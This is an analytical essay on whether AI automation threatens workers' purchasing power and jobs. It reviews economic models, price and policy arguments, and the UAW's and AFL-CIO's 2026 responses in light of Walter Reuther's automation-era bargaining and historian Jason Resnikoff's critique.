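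In this model, Reich's proposals would help people get by but would not slow automation. A basic income that everyone receives adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates, so it doesn't change the firm's choice. A tax on profits doesn't change it either, because a firm that keeps only 70 percent of its profit still prefers the larger profit. The two economists add that their result does not cover every kind of basic income.

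Retraining and profit sharing would narrow the gap. So would severance pay won through bargaining, which works much as Reuther meant the guaranteed annual wage to. This gives some support to Payne's preference for bargaining, although severance would have to replace all the lost spending to close the gap completely.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not argue that this is already happening on a large scale. The sign would be profits falling while companies lay off many workers, which they say would take more and faster displacement than has occurred so far. Their result also reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs. Spending would then rise, but each firm would get only a fraction of the benefit, so firms would automate too little.

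### Does the money disappear?

Critics of the purchasing-power argument say that it leaves out where the replaced worker's wages go. Suppose the worker in the example earned $50,000 and the AI that replaces him costs $30,000. The firm's owners gain $20,000, and the other $30,000 goes to the company that supplies the AI, which pays its staff, its electricity bill and its own shareholders. If the people who receive the $50,000 spend or invest all of it, total spending in the economy need not fall.

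Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer only part of this. In their basic model, owners buy nothing from the industry. If owners spend some of their profits there, the gap narrows, but it cannot close if the lost spending exceeds the saving. In the twenty-firm example, $10,000 would still be missing if owners spent all $20,000 on the firms' products. But the model leaves out any rise in AI suppliers' purchases as automation spreads, and it counts money that goes to other industries as lost. They argue that looking at one industry understates the danger, since layoffs there also reduce sales elsewhere. Looking at one industry can also overstate the danger, because the people who receive the savings may spend them elsewhere, so the model is better evidence about a trap within one industry than about total demand.

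*The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that even if AI makes a few people fantastically rich, they will have to spend their money somewhere, and that this will create new service industries. Rich people save a larger share of their income than others do, so total spending holds up only if someone borrows or invests what they save. In 2026 companies are investing heavily in data centers, which helps support total spending for now.

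Even if total demand holds, this reply leaves the distribution problem largely unsolved. A laid-off clerk would still need owners to want something she can do and to pay well for it. Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Anton Korinek rejects the comparison with earlier transitions. He thinks that if companies build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution."

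### Cheaper goods

Machines also make things cheaper, as Fairless argued with his $65,000 car, so people can buy more with the same money. The economist Brian Albrecht uses this point in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* against a scenario in which AI leads to layoffs, layoffs reduce spending, and companies respond by buying still more AI, with "no natural brake." He replies that prices are the brake, because when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. He adds that national output cannot grow while every kind of spending on it shrinks, because output and spending are the same total measured in different ways.

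Gresham (2026) argues in *AI won't break the economy because robots don't buy things* that machines were never the customers. This replies to Reuther's question, though Gresham doesn't mention him. The machines that picked cotton, for example, bought nothing, but they made it so cheap that mills, clothing makers and shops grew.

Prices matter even in the layoff-trap model. In its basic version, firms produce and sell the same amount however many people they replace, but the price falls. The losses are therefore in money rather than unsold cars. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that when AI also raises output, their measure of welfare understates how much more people can consume.

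Lower prices help people in proportion to what they have to spend. If the price of a $40,000 car falls to $30,000, a buyer who still has a salary saves $10,000, while someone who has lost his job may not be able to afford the car at either price. His mortgage payments do not fall with the price of cars. When prices and incomes fall together across the economy, as they did in the early 1930s, debts become harder to repay and people may cut their spending further. Falling prices are therefore a stronger reply to the purchasing-power argument when one industry automates than when incomes are falling everywhere.

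### What governments can do

Governments can make up for missing private spending by cutting taxes, as Congress did in 1964, by paying higher benefits or by buying more themselves. Central banks can also lower interest rates. If machines are producing more than people can afford, these policies can raise spending without much inflation, because there are more goods to buy.

In the twenty-firm example, suppose unemployment benefits replace $12,000 of each displaced worker's lost spending, and the government funds them without reducing anyone else's spending. The firms then lose $18,000 in sales for every $20,000 they save, so each gains $2,000 even when all of them automate, and the trap disappears. The benefits go directly to displaced workers. A general tax cut could bring total spending back to the same level, but most of the money would go to people who still have incomes, and a displaced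 worker would gain only if their spending led someone to hire him.

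## Reuther as a model for unions and lawmakers, and the historians' objection

Reuther wanted union contracts to provide much of the security displaced workers needed, with government filling the gaps. The union he led is now preparing to bargain over AI. Its leaders often argue as he did, though they rarely mention him.

### The UAW and the AFL-CIO in 2026

In April 2026 Shawn Fain, the UAW's president, joined Senator Bernie Sanders and other union leaders at the Capitol to warn about AI, which he compared to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of the 1990s. According to the Miami Herald's *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*, Fain recalled promises that NAFTA would create millions of jobs and that anyone who lost out would get retraining. He said it destroyed millions of jobs instead. Most economists put the losses much lower, but Reuther also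 called for retraining, and the memory of NAFTA helps explain why promises of it no longer reassure many car workers.

Fain also cited the UAW's constitution, which warns against the worker becoming "an adjunct to the tool, rather than its master." Shapero, in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, quotes him as saying, "We will not be made an adjunct to the tool of AI." Fain took this language from the union's founding document, not from Reuther. It also raises a problem that the purchasing-power argument leaves out, which is that workers can keep their jobs and wages but lose any say over how they do their work.

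Fain had quoted Reuther on a different subject two months earlier, at a UAW political conference in Washington. According to People's World's *UAW's Fain sets agenda for political activists*, he reminded the crowd that Reuther said the purpose of the labor movement was "to change society for the better." His four demands there were better wages, secure pensions, public health insurance for all and more time off.

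Fain returned to AI in June at the UAW's convention in Detroit, calling AI and humanoid robots a "profound threat." He said wages had not kept up with soaring productivity, and he wanted the union to stop companies from using AI to make fewer people work harder, faster and longer. The Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat* predicts that protection from automation will be central when the union bargains with the Detroit carmakers in 2028, but notes that Fain did not specify any demands.

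The delegates' main decisions were to raise strike pay to $550 a week and to let the union spend $100 million from its strike fund on organizing and contract campaigns (Labor Notes, *Auto Worker Delegates Back Union's Fighting Direction at UAW Convention*, 2026). The UAW (2026) mentions neither AI nor Reuther in its summary of the day Fain spoke. Members reelected Fain to a second term in October with 68 percent of the vote, according to Labor Notes' *UAW President Shawn Fain Wins Reelection Victory* (2026).

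The AFL-CIO, the federation that Reuther's CIO helped to form in December 1955, has a more detailed position. *Resolution 7* (2026), which delegates passed in June, demands that employers bargain over the development and deployment of AI, that workers share in the economic gains, and that companies and government pay for a stronger safety net. This is very close to Reuther's program, but the passage on AI doesn't mention him. The AFL-CIO asks for more than Reuther did in one respect, because he assumed that the machines would come, while it wants working people to decide "how and whether" employers use AI.

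The federation's members disagree about whether to try to stop AI. Sanders wants a moratorium on new data centers, but union leaders at the same convention told Axios that they oppose one (*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026). Data centers give electricians, plumbers and carpenters steady work. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on building them reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. The president of the office employees' union, whose members do the kind of work AI might replace, wants labor to oppose data center construction. Unions with such different interests can agree much more easily to demand a share of the gains from AI than to stop it.

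### A shorter week

Fain has proposed a 32-hour week as a way to share the gains, though he has not made it a formal AI demand. He said at the April event that he had been pressing for it, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, which adds that some AI enthusiasts also expect shorter hours. The UAW asked the Detroit carmakers for 32 hours at 40 hours' pay in its 2023 strike, without success.

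The economist Alex Tabarrok has made the general case for shorter hours. The Fortune article *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his observation that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week can involve the same amount of work. People hear the first as a catastrophe and the second as wonderful.

Suppose a firm employs 100 people for 40 hours a week at $30 an hour, and AI then lets it produce the same output with 40 percent fewer hours.

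| | People employed | Hours each | Weekly pay each | Total weekly wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 100 | 40 | $1,200 | $120,000 |
| **Layoffs** | 60 | 40 | $1,200 | $72,000 |
| **Three-day week, same hourly pay** | 100 | 24 | $720 | $72,000 |
| **Three-day week, same weekly pay** | 100 | 24 | $1,200 | $120,000 |

The third row shows the outcome Reich warns of, in which employers cut pay along with hours. Nobody loses a job, but everyone loses 40 percent of their income, and the firm saves exactly as much as it would by laying off 40 people. The fourth row is what Fain and Reuther had in mind. It requires a raise from $30 to $50 an hour. The firm can afford that only if the AI costs almost nothing and the firm gives up the whole saving. In practice the two sides would bargain over the $48,000 a week, less whatever the AI costs. Tabarrok's arithmetic shows that there is a saving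 to share, and how much of it workers get depends on their bargaining power.

History supports Tabarrok on jobs. By his calculation, Americans worked nearly 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and work about 1,800 now, without a matching rise in unemployment. Hourly pay rose by much more than hours fell, so people had more money as well as more time. But at the average pace since 1870, cutting hours by a fifth, as Fain wants, would take nearly 70 years.

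Employers also do not give workers the time AI saves unprompted. Lichtenberg quotes Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, who said that AI had cut a task from eight hours to two, "but now I can get 20 hours of work."

Reuther is an awkward authority for the 32-hour week. According to a 2020 essay in the magazine The American Interest on the automation scare, the AFL-CIO campaigned for 30 hours' work at 40 hours' pay, but Reuther was unenthusiastic because he doubted that Americans would use the leisure "intelligently." In 1957 he had announced a four-day week as his union's goal, but as bargaining approached the next year he replaced it with profit sharing.

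### One precedent, opposed policies

*The American Interest* draws directly on Reuther in two paragraphs. It describes how he and other union leaders saw automation as "more blessing than curse," in the historian David Steigerwald's phrase, because it could eliminate the dirtiest jobs and let workers move up to overseeing machines. He at first took neither side in the economists' dispute over unemployment, but as factory jobs kept disappearing, he put more emphasis on federal training and on aid to the towns that had lost them.

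The essay's main lesson is that ignoring automation after the early forecasts failed was a bigger mistake than the forecasts themselves. Public debate ended almost overnight in the mid-1960s, and hardly anyone was still discussing what to do when machines began to eliminate many factory jobs after the recession of 1973–74. *The American Interest* concedes that trade and outsourcing may have caused most of the later losses.

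A 2023 Washington Post history, which the history site Bunk republished in part, treats the 1966 commission as the model, rather than Reuther, who served on it. It describes the commission's proposals as radical and suggests that AI may require similarly bold action.

In *Lessons From 1955*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Kevin Frazier (2025), a fellow at the University of Texas, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the 1955 hearings. He doesn't mention Reuther, who testified at them. He wants Congress to put growth first by removing obstacles for small businesses and giving tax incentives to firms that use AI to create new products instead of cutting staff. He would add flexible retraining, better data on which jobs AI affects, and a duty on companies to bear some of the burden on the people affected. He opposes what he considers premature regulation, such as New York's RAISE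 Act, which aims to prevent AI catastrophes and has since become law.

The old reports support both readings because each combined growth with help for the people it left behind. Frazier emphasizes the growth, while the Post emphasizes the help. Later history doesn't show which mattered more, because growth came but Congress never enacted the commission's income and job guarantees.

Frazier's case against regulation is the weakest part of his comparison. The subcommittee was studying employment, so it had little reason to ask whether a machine might discriminate against job applicants or help someone build a weapon. Frazier acknowledges that the 1955 framework does not directly cover disinformation or biased algorithms, and its omission of such dangers is not evidence that lawmakers should leave them unregulated.

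His point about employers has better support. He observes that big companies in the 1950s and 1960s often paid for retraining, relocation and early retirement, partly to keep labor relations stable. Ford agreed in 1955 to pay laid-off workers because the UAW was ready to strike. About a third of American workers belonged to unions then, compared with about a tenth now. Although he doesn't draw this conclusion, getting companies to behave that way again would take either stronger unions or a law that does what unions did.

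Retraining has a mixed record as well. Under the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, about a million people entered federal training programs and some 600,000 finished. A 1968 report found no evidence that the program had appreciably lowered unemployment, though that would have been hard for it to do, since the people who finished made up less than 1 percent of the labor force. But training can't create jobs, which is why both Reuther and the commission wanted it alongside other measures.

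### Resnikoff's objection

The historian Jason Resnikoff, a former UAW organizer who teaches at the University of Groningen, sees Reuther as an example of what unions should avoid. In *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, he argues that union leaders accepted employers' account of automation and so gave away something more important than money.

He objects to the claim that machines were bound to replace human labor and that nobody in particular had decided it. A Ford vice president coined the word "automation" in the 1940s, and its meaning stayed vague. Managers used it both for machines that did a worker's job and for changes that left people doing the work at a faster pace. Both raise output per worker, so a manager who installs a new line and then speeds it up can credit the machine with all the gain. Reuther's example of the engine line doesn't show how hard the remaining workers had to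 work.

Something similar happened in offices, where employers bought computers to save on clerks but ended up hiring more, many of them poorly paid women who punched data cards all day. Fairless had treated growing numbers of office workers as good news. Resnikoff would reply that a job count doesn't show whether the jobs got worse.

Car workers described this at the time. In the mid-1950s, one said, "All Automation has meant to us is unemployment and overwork," and that they got both at once. Black workers often fared worst, because employers kept them in foundries and other punishing jobs. In the late 1960s the League of Revolutionary Black Workers, a group of Detroit car workers, said that newly hired Black workers often had "to do the work of two white men." They had a bitter name for this that combined a racial slur with "automation."

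Black workers also had less chance of moving up to better jobs. Around 1960, barely 1 percent of apprentices in the UAW's skilled trades programs were Black. Reuther supported civil rights, but his plan for displaced workers depended on opportunities that his own union had not opened to everyone.

This testimony can't show how common speed-up was, and not every Black car worker read the situation as Resnikoff does. James Boggs, who worked at Chrysler and wrote about the industry, believed that automation really would bring a "workless society." The man who complained of unemployment and overwork was describing two problems that can occur together. But the UAW treated speed-up as real in 1949, when Ford workers struck over it for more than three weeks.

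Resnikoff thinks the union then retreated. In the Treaty of Detroit, its five-year contract with General Motors in 1950, the UAW won pensions, protection against inflation and yearly raises linked to rising productivity, while the company kept its authority over production. In his view, the union gave up its claim to a say over "production standards," meaning which machines came onto the factory floor and how people worked with them. He argues that belief in unstoppable technical progress gave Reuther's leadership "cover" for the retreat.

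He also cites evidence of how union officials thought. At a 1957 meeting of senior officials from ten big unions, Sylvia Gottlieb of the Communications Workers warned against labor becoming known as "weepers" about automation and advised the officials to also acknowledge its benefits. The packinghouse workers' union let companies bring in power tools in return for somewhat better pensions and transfer rights, and steered members who lost their jobs into training. Its president later said the training had prepared people to be "unemployed at a higher level of skill."

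Resnikoff regards "AI" as the same kind of word. He expects employers to use AI mainly to break skilled jobs into cheaper ones, for example by paying a screenwriter less to polish machine-made drafts. They can also use it to hide human labor. He writes that workers in the Philippines handled more than 70 percent of orders at some American drive-throughs with an ordering system that its maker called AI-driven.

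His account of the technology is outdated. In *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, an interview with Checa, he called language models useful but "narrow tools." A machine that turns eight hours of office work into two is doing much of the work itself, and hidden labor can't account for most of what current models do. Call-center staff in one study handled about 14 percent more calls with AI, which he treats as evidence of people working faster. But new staff gained the most and fewer of them quit, which is not what one would expect if the job had simply become more grueling.

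His argument about control still holds despite this criticism. Manos's remark shows that a company can have a very capable machine and still expect its staff to produce more. As AI becomes more capable, it matters more who decides whether the hours it saves become time off, layoffs or a heavier workload.

Resnikoff wants unions to be able to refuse a technology. He praises the Writers Guild of America, which set out in its 2023 strike to keep AI out of scriptwriting and settled for protection of writers' pay and credits. Frazier admires the settlement because it did not ban AI. They may both be right, since a union that has threatened to refuse a tool can often get better terms for accepting it.

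### The case for Reuther's bargain

Reuther had tried to get more than money. In the General Motors strike of 1945–46, he demanded a 30 percent raise without any increase in car prices, and said that if the company couldn't afford this, it should open its books to prove it. Workers stayed out for 113 days and won a smaller raise, but General Motors kept its books closed and kept control of its prices. After that, a union leader had good reason to take what the company would concede. Resnikoff grants in the interview that control of production "was not a fight they could win," but he complains that union leaders also gave up the goal, and so had no idea of progress to offer as an alternative to the companies'.

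Car workers made substantial gains. Their pay rose with productivity for a generation, and those who lost work had an income for a while. The union also kept some control over the shop floor, because its contracts still let it strike over production standards, and in 1964 it struck General Motors largely over working conditions.

Resnikoff's best counterexample, the West Coast dockworkers' union, is also less of an alternative than it seems. The union let shipping companies bring in containers in exchange for generous retirement benefits, so it too gave up control, though it got more in return. A younger group of dockworkers did some of the hardest work without those benefits.

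A union that blocks new machines also risks losing jobs to companies that install them. This risk was a weaker excuse for Reuther than it would be for Fain, because in the 1950s the UAW represented workers at nearly every American carmaker and could have pressed the same rules on all of them. *The UAW Needs a Strategy for the Future of Manufacturing* (Rinberg, 2026) reports that non-union production is now approaching two-thirds of the market. Rinberg, who writes from the left, wants the union to end its habit of collaborating with management and fight for workers' control. He also admits that militancy in the plants won't be enough while companies compete this way, and proposes planning production through public purchasing of affordable electric cars and transit.

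The 32-hour week would test both sides of this dispute. At full pay, it would raise hourly labor costs as much as Reuther's four-day week would have. A carmaker could offset the added cost with better machines or a faster line, and a contract that set only hours and pay would let the company choose.
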